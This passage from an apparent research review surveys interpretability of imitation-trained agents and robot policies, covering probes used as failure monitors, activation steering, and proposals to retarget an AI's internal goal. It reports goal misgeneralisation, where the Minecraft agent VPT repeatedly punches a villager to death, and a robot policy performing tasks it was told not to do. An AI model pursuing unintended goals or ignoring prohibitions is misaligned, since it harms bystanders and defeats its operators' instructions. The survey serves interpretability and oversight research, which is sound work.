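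Chen, Du and colleagues have good evidence that these models do not sample exactly from a posterior, though they may still approximate it usefully. In one type of bandit, GDPT's performance was close to Thompson sampling's even though its action probabilities differed, so good performance is not enough to show that a model samples from a posterior.

Posterior sampling describes which actions a model chooses and how often, while Fang and Rajan's tags describe how a network might compute them, so both could be true of the same model. They could be compared in the tree maze before the agent has found the goal. Fang and Rajan report that, without reward information, the model goes to the parent by default unless it is at the root. A posterior sampler would usually do the same, because the goal is more likely to be elsewhere in the tree than below the agent. But if every branch end is still equally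 likely to hold the goal, it would choose the parent only half the time one level below the root, three quarters of the time two levels below, and more often further down. Fang and Rajan pooled all states below the root, so their published result doesn't show whether the model's choices follow this pattern.

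## What has been found inside large policies trained on demonstrations?

Large policies trained on demonstrations take camera or game images as input instead of a symbolic grid, and they have far too many parameters for anyone to trace a behaviour weight by weight the way Joseph did with his two-headed model. Most findings about them concern what a probe can read from their activations and how editing those activations affects the agent's behaviour.

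### A Minecraft agent with six seconds of memory

Video PreTraining (VPT) is an agent of about 250 million parameters that plays Minecraft from the screen image, using the same keyboard and mouse actions as a person. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studies a version trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate 70,000 hours of human play, using actions that another model had inferred from the videos. It then spent more than 230,000 in-game hours learning to obtain a diamond pickaxe through reinforcement learning. Any of its behaviour could therefore come from the demonstrations, the later rewards or both.

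The agent makes an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2%. A successful run takes 3 to 10 minutes, but the transformer's context covers only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. To see how the agent keeps track of such a long task, Jucys and colleagues plotted the attention weights of all 64 heads. At every moment, some heads attend to the last three or four frames. Others keep attending to particular earlier frames, such as the one in which a block of dirt broke or a message about a new tool appeared. Jucys and colleagues suggest that these key-frames indicate which part of the task the agent has reached, though they call this speculative.

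The agent needs its memory. When the memory was reset at every step, the agent barely managed to chop a single log and never crafted anything. This test removes the recent frames along with the key-frames, though, so it can't show what the key-frames are for. One head attends to every fourth frame, and it kept doing so when the agent was shown the same frame 1,000 times. The pattern therefore does not simply copy a rhythm in the images, such as the four-frame swing of the agent's arm.

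For the ablations, Jucys and colleagues recorded a 300-frame episode. At each frame they set the 8,192 attention outputs to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the probability of attacking changed. Zeroing an output had a noticeable effect only when that probability was not already close to 0% or 100%.

Part of this pattern comes from measuring effects as changes in probability. Suppose an ablation lowers the log odds of attacking by 1. If the agent was at 50%, the probability drops to 27%, but if it was at 99.99%, it drops only to 99.97%. Jucys and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis with log probabilities and got nearly the same picture. But log probabilities also change little near 100%. In this example, they fall by 0.62 in the first case and by less than 0.0002 in the second. They don't have this problem near 0%, where the second analysis did reveal some effects.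 Logit differences would avoid it at both ends. Sonia Joseph and colleagues had used them in earlier work on VPT, and found that ablating one first-layer head clearly changed the preference for attacking, although the agent completed its task as well as before. So a single attention output rarely changes what a confident agent does, but it may still contribute to the choice.

### The villager under the leaves

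VPT starts almost every episode by walking to the nearest tree and punching the trunk. Jucys and colleagues replaced a trunk with a villager in brown clothes, who stood under leaves and was held in place by invisible blocks. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. In ordinary villages, it sometimes attacked villagers who stood under leaves, but stopped attacking when they ran away.

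Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. But they also say that VPT mistakes the villager for a tree trunk, which fits a simpler explanation in which VPT's goal is still wood and it misidentifies the villager. The internal evidence weakly supports this explanation. A visualisation of the fifth layer of the image-processing network shows no clear boundary between the villager and the tree, and maps of which pixels most affect the output suggest that, from a distance, the agent relies more on the foliage than on the trunk. A more direct test would be to find a "tree" direction in VPT and check whether the villager activates it, but nobody has done this.

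They also tried a crude fix that blocked every attack unless the agent gave it a probability above 99%. The agent left the villager alone and still chopped a tree, so it was probably less confident about the villager than about real wood. Later it got stuck trying to dig through grass. STEVE-1, an agent built on VPT that follows written commands, made a similar error. When told to chop trees in a village, it spent several minutes demolishing a house.

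In an early steering attempt described in an appendix, Jucys and colleagues subtracted the activations for an empty field from those for a tree, multiplied the difference by three and added it to the output of the first transformer block's MLP. The agent then punched empty air. When they reversed the sign, it would not punch a tree directly in front of it. The first edit also left the agent unable to complete tasks it had managed before. The direction therefore controls attacking, but adding it everywhere doesn't make the agent look for trees sensibly.

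### From images and an instruction to a movement

Most recent interpretability work on imitation-trained policies concerns vision-language-action models. Such a model receives camera images, a written instruction and usually the positions of the robot's joints. It turns image patches and words into tokens. A transformer pretrained on images and text, called the backbone, processes these tokens. The model then outputs an action chunk, a sequence of actions that the robot carries out before the model receives new images.

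Models differ in how they produce the chunk. OpenVLA, an open-source model, generates each action as a series of tokens, much as a language model generates words. Its variant OpenVLA-OFT computes 56 action vectors at once, and a small MLP turns them into eight actions of seven numbers each. π0.5, an open model from Physical Intelligence, has a second stream of transformer layers called the action expert. The action expert refines random noise into a chunk over several steps, using what the backbone has computed.

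Researchers can read activations at the image and word positions of the backbone, at the action positions, or inside the action expert. Many average over all the positions in a layer to get one vector per decision, which is convenient but mixes information about the scene with information about the upcoming movement.

### Reading what a movement will do

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent meaningful properties as directions in their activations, which a linear probe can read and steering can shift. A probe on a language model usually looks for a fixed property, such as the language of a sentence. A robot's situation changes with its own actions, so Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, asked whether a robot policy's activations also encode the effect a given action would have.

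They tested OpenVLA-OFT on one task from LIBERO-10, a set of long simulated household tasks. The robot has to put a white mug on one plate and a yellow-and-white mug on another. They collected 788 states from 50 layouts and tried 32 different action chunks in each of 404 states. Their probe has two parts:

predicted position after the chunk = static part (activations) + increment (activations, chunk)

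The static part estimates where the mug is now. The increment estimates how far the chunk will move it. It multiplies the activations by a summary of the chunk, so the same chunk can have different effects in different states. Jeong and colleagues compared it with an additive version, in which a chunk has the same effect in every state. On held-out episodes, the multiplicative version explained 90% to 98% of the variance in the mugs' movement, and the additive version explained 80% to 95%. Nonlinear probes did at most slightly better.

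They also report that, for mug heights after the chunk, the static part alone explains 62% to 64% of the variance and the two parts together explain 95% to 96%. This comparison is less informative because the static part receives no information about which chunk the robot will carry out. The gap between the multiplied and additive increments, which ranges from 0.03 to 0.10, is better evidence. Even this gap may require little foresight in the network. A mug moves with the gripper when held and mostly stays put otherwise, so if the activations record which mug the robot is holding, the probe could predict much of the rest from that.

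Jeong and colleagues steered the model by pushing its activations in the direction that most increases the probe's predicted outcome. They computed this direction by applying the chain rule through the model's action MLP, so it reflects how changes in the activations affect the outcome through the actions. They tested seven quantities, such as the height of a mug, in 20 held-out states each. In 138 of the 140 cases, the quantity rose steadily as they pushed further. The median effect over the tested range was 9 to 13 millimetres. The static probe's own direction did much worse and often moved the quantity the wrong way, so a direction that predicts a property well can be useless for controlling it.

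### A clock or a progress meter?

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, used a simpler probe to detect failures while the robot is working. They labelled each moment of a successful demonstration with the share of its time remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and trained a linear probe to read that share from π0.5's backbone. The alarm score is

score = remaining share read by the probe − (1 − t/μ)

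where t is the current step and μ is the average length of a success. If successes take 100 steps and the probe reads 0.7 at step 60, the score is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, which means the robot is behind schedule.

In simulation, they trained the probe on 300 successful trajectories from six tasks in the VLABench benchmark and tested it on 600 new attempts, half of them failures. The probe's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, was 0.909. SAFE, a detector that also trains on failures, reached 0.930. The probe adds only 0.026 milliseconds per decision, but with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught only 64% of failures by the end of the episode.

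Elapsed time may explain some of the result. At step 150, the expected remaining share is −0.5, so the score is 0.5 even if the probe outputs 0, meaning "finished". Any attempt that runs long enough will trigger the alarm, whatever the activations contain. None of the competing monitors in the study uses elapsed time alone, so it is hard to tell how much the probe contributes.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on PaliGemma, the image-and-text model that π0.5 was built from. The probe explained 69% of the variance in progress on successful attempts, compared with 83% for π0.5. They attribute the difference to training on actions, but π0.5 had also been fine-tuned on these tasks. Either way, most of the information about progress was available in a model that had never controlled a robot.

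In 120 attempts at six tasks on a real robot arm, the probe distinguished failed moments from successful ones with a reported average AUROC of 0.78. The simple mean of the six published task scores is only 0.72, because the probe scored 0.26, worse than chance, on pouring coffee beans. FAIL-Detect, a competing monitor with a reported average of 0.69, has a simple mean of 0.76. The published averages may combine the tasks differently, but whether the probe outperforms FAIL-Detect depends on the averaging method.

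### Naming the features behind a failure

Detecting a failure doesn't identify its cause. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, for example, the policy may have misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these causes using sparse autoencoders trained separately on each token position.

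They wrote a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the times the feature was active, and the name had to pass the same test on new episodes. For OpenVLA, the new episodes included a task that was not in the autoencoder's training data. Some names passed, but none did for neurons, random directions or an autoencoder trained on activations from an untrained copy of OpenVLA. Swann and colleagues had earlier reported that fewer than one in 200 OpenVLA features was general and that the rest fired on a narrow set of episodes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute that result to averaging over positions before training the autoencoder.

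They then tested whether the features affect behaviour by holding one feature at a high value throughout an episode. On OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Steering with random directions barely moved the arm.

On π0.5, the same edit pushed the arm the wrong way. Holding the feature named "move in +x" at a high value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06, compared with 0.48 for random features. The name did accurately describe when the feature is active. Ahmed and colleagues found that every direction in π0.5's activations that predicts such a decision, including those found by ordinary probes, has this reversed effect on the action. They don't explain why. Anyone steering π0.5 by feature names would have to test the sign of each feature's effect.

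For detection, a linear model turns the recent activity of the named features into a failure score. Because the score is a sum, it splits exactly into a contribution from each concept. The table compares it with a monitor that reads the full activations, using the main version of each:

| Policy and tasks | Named features, AUROC | Full activations, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three LIBERO suites | 1.00, 0.89, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.91, 0.92 |
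| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| LingBot-VLA, two tasks | 0.58, 0.72 | 0.60, 0.63 |
| π0.5, real robot, two tasks | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.74, 0.61 |

Restricting the monitor to named features lowers its accuracy only slightly, and in simulation it halved the false alarms on π0.5. The confidence intervals for the real-robot scores include chance, partly because the operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds. Ahmed and colleagues compared their monitor with a time limit that raised the alarm once an attempt had run longer than 95% of successful ones. The time limit reacted 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, while the monitor using named features reacted after 10 to 28.

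The explanations are much less accurate than the alarms. A language model summarized the largest contributions in a short note, but it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and about a third of π0.5 cases. Ahmed and colleagues blame the list of concepts, which doesn't cover enough phases of the tasks. The language model is not the main problem, because a mechanical rule using the same record did about as well.

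### Steering toward success

Two methods use a handful of successful and failed attempts to steer a robot policy without retraining it. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, build a filter from 15 attempts per task. For the successes, they measure how much the action expert's activations vary along each direction, and give the direction the weight

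variance / (variance + 1/α²)

where α is a setting. Directions with a lot of variation get a weight near 1 and the rest a weight near 0. They do the same for the failures, then combine the two sets so as to keep directions that are prominent in successes but not in failures. If a direction has weights of 0.9 for success and 0.1 for failure, its combined weight is about 0.82. If both weights are 0.9, the combined weight is about 0.10. While the robot runs, the filter scales each direction by

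1 − β + β × combined weight

With β = 0.5, the first direction keeps 91% of its strength and the second 55%.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SteerAct*, use 24 attempts to pick one sparse-autoencoder feature per task. They choose the feature whose rises and falls in activity over short stretches differ most between successes and failures. During a new attempt, the program compares the feature's pattern so far with both groups. It adds or subtracts the feature's direction only if it has enough history for a comparison and the pattern is closer to the failures than to the successes.

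The table shows success rates before and after steering. The COAST results come from its simplest version, which uses a single filter per task, and the SteerAct results come from edits on the backbone side.

| Method | Policy | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAST | π0.5, partly trained | LIBERO-10 | 43% | 76% |
| COAST | π0.5, partly trained | MetaWorld, ten tasks | 69% | 94% |
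| COAST | π0.5 | RoboCasa | 40% | 55% |
| COAST | GR00T N1.5 | RoboCasa | 59% | 75% |
| COAST | Diffusion Policy | RoboCasa | 32% | 45% |
| SteerAct | π0.5 | RoboTwin 2.0 | 69.0% | 77.7% |
| SteerAct | π0.5 | DexJoCo | 62.3% | 71.9% |
| SteerAct | Fast-WAM | RoboTwin 2.0 | 69.3% | 78.6% |
| SteerAct | Fast-WAM | DexJoCo | 23.3% | 26.8% |

COAST's largest gains come from models taken from an early point in fine-tuning. Miao and colleagues used these because the finished models produce too few failures on LIBERO and MetaWorld to use as examples. More training would also have helped on those benchmarks. The RoboCasa results are more relevant to a finished policy, and there COAST improved GR00T by 16 points and Diffusion Policy by 13. On a real robot, COAST raised π0.5's average success by about 40 points over three tasks, with 15 attempts at each.

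Miao and colleagues also report that a filter from one task can help with another, sometimes more than the task's own filter. Some of these figures are impossible as labelled. For example, a task with a 60% success rate is listed as gaining 80 points from another task's filter. The figures become possible if the table's labels for the filter's source task and the task it was applied to are swapped, but then the comparison with a task's own filter no longer holds.

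The test of SteerAct was larger, with 200 attempts per task. On a real robot, SteerAct raised average success over three tasks from 31.1% to 52.2%, with 90 attempts per method. It makes each decision about 8% slower with π0.5 and 12% slower with Fast-WAM, a related type of policy called a world-action model. The timing of the steering seems to matter more than its direction. On VLABench, SteerAct raised success from 23.6% to 36.1%, but without the two checks that determine whether to intervene, success was 22.4%, slightly below the unsteered model.

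Zhou and colleagues also tested COAST and found little benefit. With π0.5, it scored 68.4% on RoboTwin 2.0, compared with 69.0% without steering, and 65.3% on DexJoCo, compared with 62.3%. On the real robot, success fell from 31.1% to 21.1% with COAST, though with 90 attempts each the gap could be chance. They say they used COAST's positive-only variant, which should ignore failures, yet they describe it as built from both successes and failures. In Miao and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-10, the positive-only variant reached 63%, well below the 76% of the single contrastive filter. The two papers therefore don't directly contradict each other, but no other team has yet reproduced COAST's gains.

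They also disagree about where to intervene. Miao and colleagues argue that the backbone encodes the task correctly but the action expert fails to use that information, so they edit the action expert. Zhou and colleagues got better results on RoboTwin 2.0 by intervening in the backbone (77.7%) than in the action expert (70.9%). Because the methods differ in many other ways, these results don't settle where the failures originate.

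### Doing a task better, or doing another task

Higher success after steering shows that an edit can help the policy with a task it was already attempting, but not that the edit acted on a representation of the task. COAST and SteerAct both choose directions by comparing successes and failures at the same instruction, so those directions could correspond to a steadier grip or better timing in closing the gripper. COAST's filter can only weaken directions that are already present, so it is poorly suited to giving the policy a different goal. SteerAct could in principle add one, but it selects features by their association with success, regardless of what they represent.

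Jeong and colleagues' experiment comes closer, because it steered the robot toward a chosen mug. In one episode, they applied the edit at every decision for 2.4 seconds. Steering toward the yellow-and-white mug brought the gripper to within 24.1 centimetres of it, compared with 26.9 without steering, but the robot still headed for the white one. The edit takes place just before the final MLP, after the network has processed the instruction, so it probably changes the arm's path without affecting the choice of object. Ahmed and colleagues' clamps likewise force the arm in a direction without giving it another task.

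To test whether activations can change the task a robot performs, researchers have to supply activations from another instruction and watch what the robot does. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) records the activations of a successful episode and writes them, at every step, into a second episode that has no instruction, a different target object in the same scene, or a different scene. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) patches activations from the wrong task into four policies, including π0.5. It reports a bottleneck through which task information controls the actions, but does not claim that every architecture has one.

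Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) report the clearest result in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*. They studied OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal, a suite whose tasks share one scene, so the instruction has to determine what the robot does. Adding a fixed vector at the instruction tokens in layer 8 redirected the robot in 12 of 18 attempts.

In later layers, the edit has to cover more positions. Only patching every action token redirected the robot, which it did in 15 of 18 attempts at layer 24. Patching just the last token of the prompt did not, even though the first action depends mostly on that token from layer 16 onward. An edit can thus change the first action without changing the course of the episode, probably because later action tokens can still depend on the original instruction.

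Srivastava and Aqlan also gave OpenVLA instructions that forbade a task. The model carried out the forbidden task in 79% of attempts, about as often as it completed tasks it was told to do (78%). The instruction evidently affects which task the robot carries out, but the words "do not" had no detectable effect.

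## Can behaviour be retargeted by changing what the model represents as its goal?

Retargeting means changing what an agent pursues by editing its internal representation of its goal, while leaving its abilities intact. The best-known proposal is John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). It argued that with good enough interpretability tools, people could find where a future, highly capable AI system holds its goal and write a better one there. Wentworth called this "Just Retarget the Search". Bloom and Bailey later listed retargeting the search in MemoryDT as one of several outcomes that would count as a success for their project.

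### The premises of the argument

Wentworth assumes that the system has developed a general-purpose search process and has an internal concept of whatever people want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends". Researchers would then find both and set the input of the search to that concept. For this to work, the system must really search, its goal must be a separate input to that search, and researchers must be able to find that input and overwrite it with the goal they want.

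A commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that trained systems will search in this way, because search takes more computation than rules of thumb and training favours efficiency. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then the quality of the result would depend mostly on how well it generates candidates, and changing the final criterion wouldn't change how it generates them.

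The reply was that a search can work without trying every option. The A* algorithm, for instance, extends the route with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the destination can serve as the estimate, and it takes little computation because it ignores the walls. It can be calculated for any destination, so it remains useful when the destination changes. Wentworth expects trained systems to contain general methods for producing such estimates.

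It is harder to say whether the goal is a separate input. Another commenter cited Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised rules for judging whether a move helps to win. If someone changed its aim to having as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but those rules and its stored endgame results would be useless. Wentworth accepted that specialised shortcuts are often faster, but replied that systems relying on them would be too narrow to pose the greatest risks. He also pointed out that people can take on arbitrary tasks, from shipping books by Christmas to finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, so at least one kind of general agent has a search that accepts new goals.

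A general search process probably also calls itself on smaller problems. For example, an agent that has to leave a locked room first searches for a way to reach the key. Overwriting every goal in the system would break these smaller searches, so Wentworth proposes replacing only the goal of the "outermost call", which in this example is leaving the room. The commenter who had doubted the search premise found this design plausible but still expected real systems to depend more on training in their domain.

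Finding the goal requires very good interpretability tools. The same commenter preferred methods that still work with poor tools, such as debate, in which one model can point out suspicious activity in another model's neurons without anyone understanding the whole network. Retargeting can't use such partial findings. Wentworth's argument is conditional on great interpretability tools, so this objection limits when retargeting applies but doesn't refute his argument.

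The last step, writing in the right goal, depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis (roughly, that different learners arrive at similar concepts), which implies that the system has a concept close to the one people want. Wentworth concedes that his method doesn't determine which goal to choose, and that a slightly wrong one could be disastrous in a superintelligent system. He guesses that "user intention" is easier to express in a system's own terms than "human values", and that researchers would have to repeat the edit during training, while the search is still forming.

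The search premise is in doubt for the models in this report, because no one has shown that a decision transformer searches. The best evidence of competing plans comes from Sokoban networks that learned by acting in the environment rather than from offline data. *Searching for Goals*, discussed below, also says that the Sokoban environment makes retargeting infeasible. A gridworld can still test a weaker version of the idea, in which the network represents the object it is heading for and later layers compute how to reach it.

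### Requesting a return can select for luck

A decision transformer already has a separate input that changes its behaviour, the requested return, but this input can only select among behaviours in the recordings. In MemoryDT's corridor, a high requested return corresponds to going to the object that matches the instruction, and a return of 0 to going to the other object. The requested return therefore can't specify "go to the key", because the key is the matching object in half the rooms and the wrong one in the other half.

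Where the environment is random, the request may not even select good behaviour. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrate this with a three-action gamble. In a two-action version, "safe" always earns 1, while "gamble" earns 1 half the time and −6 the other half, an average of −2.5. Suppose the recorded player chose at random in 1,000 episodes:

| Action | Return 1 | Return −6 |
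|---|---|---|
| Safe | 500 | 0 |
| Gamble | 250 | 250 |

When the request is 1, a perfectly trained decision transformer imitates the 750 episodes with that return. A third of those are gambles, so it gambles a third of the time and earns on average

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

It could have earned 1 every time. The 250 lost gambles are evidence against gambling, but they have a different label. More recordings would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

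Always taking the most probable action would solve this particular case, since "safe" has a probability of two thirds. But if a winning gamble returned 2, every episode with a return of 2 would be a gamble. Requesting 2, the highest return in the data, would then make the model gamble every time, which is the worst policy available, with an average return of (2 − 6)/2 = −2.

Paster and colleagues prove when a model of this kind can reliably achieve a goal, assuming it has learned the recorded action probabilities exactly. For every state sₜ, it must be true that

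p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, goal achieved)

In other words, learning that the goal was achieved must not change the odds of what the environment did. The condition fails in the original gamble, where a player who gambles wins half the time overall but always wins in episodes with a return of 1.

In their experiments, the decision transformer's best average on the three-action gamble was −0.02, compared with 1.0 for Conservative Q-Learning. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, it succeeded 57% of the time, and training on all 5 million recorded frames instead of 5% of them made no difference. Their remedy, ESPER, groups trajectories independently of chance events in the environment, then labels each trajectory with its group's average return. In the two-action example, gambles would get the label −2.5 and safe choices 1, so a request of 1 would select only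 safe choices. ESPER reached 1.0 on the gamble and 81% on 2048. It makes the requested return better match what the model achieves on average, but requests still select from recorded behaviour.

This problem doesn't arise in MemoryDT's corridor, where the same actions always have the same result, but it does in Dynamic Obstacles. If a recorded agent walked through a narrow gap and survived, its run is labelled with a high return. If it made the same move and hit an obstacle, the label is −1. Requesting a high return may therefore encourage some risky moves that happened to work.

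### Four ways to send the agent to the key

Take a MemoryDT room where the instruction is a ball, the ball is on the left and the key is on the right. With a request of 0.892, the model should turn left. A researcher who wants it to turn right, toward the key, could intervene in four ways:

- change the request to 0
- edit the observation, so that the first frame shows a key as the instruction
- edit a direction, such as the instruction direction that Bloom and Bailey found
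- edit the weights, for example to favour turning right at the split

All four could produce the same right turn, so a researcher can't tell from that turn what has changed. A goal would have to hold across situations, so that the agent still ends up at the key when the room changes. A belief is what the network represents about the room, and a habit is a fixed link from a situation to an action. The table shows which object the agent should reach when a researcher keeps the edit and changes one other thing. It assumes a model that follows the task's rule perfectly, which MemoryDT doesn't quite do.

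| Edit | Swap the two targets | Make the real instruction a key | Change the request to 0 | What the edit altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request set to 0 | key | ball | (already 0) | which recorded habit the model follows |
| First frame shows a key | key | key | ball | belief |
| Instruction direction set to "key" | key | key | ball | belief |
| Weights favour turning right | ball | key | key | habit |
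| Chosen object set to "key" | key | key | key | goal |

The last row is hypothetical, because nobody has reported a direction in MemoryDT that represents the object the agent is heading for.

Weight edits are the hardest to classify because the weights determine everything the network does. The edit in the table changes a habit, but another could change how the network processes the first frame or which object it pursues. The researcher has to run the tests to find out which of these an edit has changed.

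An agent that passes all three tests might still only have a reflex for stepping toward any key in view. To test for this, one could block the direct path so that the agent has to walk away from the key before it can reach it. An agent with only the reflex should get stuck, but one that uses its goal in a search or a learned route-finding rule should still reach the key.

### What a successful edit would have to do

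*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* (2024) proposes a demanding test in which an agent trained to collect red and blue keys is edited, without retraining, to collect purple ones. If that fails, the post proposes taking the part of the network that represents the goal from a version of the agent that collects blue keys and splicing it into one that collects red keys.

The project has trained a suitable agent, but the post reports no edit yet. Training alternated rapidly between rewarding purple keys and rewarding blue ones in a 4 by 4 room, and the agent usually reached average returns between 0.9 and 0.95 on whichever colour was being rewarded. At first, the agent needed longer than one training phase to learn either task, but later it could switch within a phase. This suggests that it kept some shared structure and changed only part of the network, though the shared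 part could just be the skill of walking around the obstacle.

Unlike splicing, the purple-key test rules out the possibility that the edit merely reactivates a behaviour the agent has already practised. Together with the tests in the corridor, it suggests these criteria for successful retargeting:

- The agent reaches the new target in many layouts, including some that require a detour.
- It still responds correctly to everything else in the room, such as walls and obstacles.
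- It does about as well as an agent trained for that target, and random edits of the same size don't have this effect.
- Neither its original training nor the edit involved rewards or demonstrations for that target.

The last criterion is stricter than the definition of retargeting. Switching an agent between two goals it has already learned would still be retargeting, but weaker evidence of a general search process.

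### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

The clearest precedent is a network trained by online reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters that another team had trained with PPO to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 by 5 region. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. In mazes where it had to choose between the corner and the cheese, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

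A simple statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. One of these, the straight-line distance from the point of choice to the cheese, improved the predictions even when the model also included the number of steps along the corridors. The network is therefore more likely to head for cheese that is close in the image, even if the path to it is long.

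A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues identified by eye 11 channels that are active where the cheese is, then replaced the values in these channels with values from other mazes. The most probable action at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, along with some other information.

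They then set a single activation in one channel to +5.5, out of 32,768 activations in that layer. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect over whole mazes, they removed the cheese and calculated, for every square, the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to it:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The probability per action, averaged over all squares in 13 by 13 mazes, was 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited. These are not success rates. If every action on a 20-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the path without deviating only about once in 6,000 attempts. But the agent can correct its mistakes, and some squares are much easier to target than others.

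The edits worked worst for squares far from the path to the top-right corner, and they became less effective in larger mazes. Placing real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any edit did, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues didn't find. They also tuned the size of the edits for the best effect.

Another edit used a "cheese vector", the network's activations with the cheese in the maze minus its activations without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A "top-right vector" came from comparing a maze with a version whose open path reached further into the top-right corner. Adding that vector drew the agent toward the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. If each vector simply controlled the strength of a goal, one would expect both adding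 and subtracting it to work.

By the distinctions above, the 11 channels that Mini and colleagues call goal representations look more like a belief about where the cheese is. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, though not in every maze. The vector also transfers to other mazes, but only if their cheese is within about two squares of the original position. The agent sometimes ignores the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. The edit probably makes the network represent cheese in a new place, and the agent goes there because it already tends to approach cheese.

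The top-right vector is a better candidate for a goal edit, because the agent was already drawn to the corner without any object there. Mini and colleagues suggest that the vector raises the corner's priority. But they made it by changing the walls, so it could also make the network represent an open path that isn't there. Checking whether the agent tries to follow that path would help to distinguish these explanations.

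### Changing the weights instead

*Searching for Goals* tests both kinds of edit on a transformer, though this one also learned by acting in its environment. The agent has about 5 million parameters and plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which it gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Linear probes on the agent's activations could predict which of several likely goals it would pursue next, but probes on the raw observation alone did equally well. Steering the agent with the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals.

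The study concludes that the agent doesn't represent explicit goals in its activations, but the probe result alone can't establish this. If the best next task is obvious from the screen, a probe on the screen will predict it well whether or not the agent also represents it. The failed steering is more direct evidence, but a direction that is good for reading a property is often poor for controlling it, as Jeong and colleagues found with a robot policy.

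Editing the weights worked much better. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and used a penalty to keep the weights close to their original values. The researcher then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned copy.

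This changes what the agent does over whole episodes, but each set of weights serves only one task. Getting a new set requires first training the agent on the new reward, so the method fails the last criterion above. *Searching for Goals* interprets the weights as strengthening "reflexes", such as a tendency to attack a nearby cow. A forum version, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025), describes the search for a retargetable reasoning ability as unsuccessful. A good test of the reflex explanation would be to change the map so that the agent has to prepare for several steps before it can reach a cow.

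Averaging the weights of decision transformers trained on different tasks is another weight-level edit, meant to combine several policies in one network. It doesn't require knowing where the networks represent a goal, so even a merged model that did every task well would provide little evidence about retargeting.

Results from large robot policies are more encouraging. Srivastava and Aqlan redirected a robot to another task with an edit at the instruction tokens, though the edit probably changes which instruction the policy has encoded, much as Bloom and Bailey's edit does in the corridor.

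### The three tests proposed for MemoryDT

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Joseph lists three edits that he hoped to make once he understood the model's circuits:

- Stop the model from depending on the requested return, so that it always performs well.
- Make it depend on the requested return only when the instruction is a key.
- Make it always look back at the instruction before it chooses.

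He does not seem to have published results for any of them. The follow-up by Bloom and Bailey concerns the instruction, not the requested return.

Making the model always succeed is trivial if the user can request 0.90 every time. An edit inside the network would be informative only if it made the model succeed while the input still requests 0. Joseph's patching results suggest this would be difficult, because information about the request seemed to reach the decision from several places. A successful edit would disable a switch between recorded behaviours, but the agent would still pursue whichever object matches the instruction.

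Making the requested return matter only when the instruction is a key would come closer to changing a goal. At a request of 0, the model would still fail as requested when told to fetch a key, by going to the ball. When told to fetch a ball, it would ignore the request and go to the ball anyway. It would therefore head for the ball in all four rooms, as if its goal had been set to "ball". At a request of 0.90, it would follow the instruction again, which would distinguish it from a model whose goal was "ball". A fixed vector added in every episode would probably not be enough, since the effect of the edit has to depend on the instruction.

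The model already looks back in one of the four rooms. If the look-back edit made it do so in every room, that would show that a researcher can find and trigger a sequence of actions that takes several forward passes. The agent might still ignore what it sees when it looks back, in which case the edit would have copied the movement without its apparent purpose. To test this, a researcher could replace the instruction object while the agent is walking down the corridor and see whether its final choice changes.

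## Why do these models receive less interpretability work?

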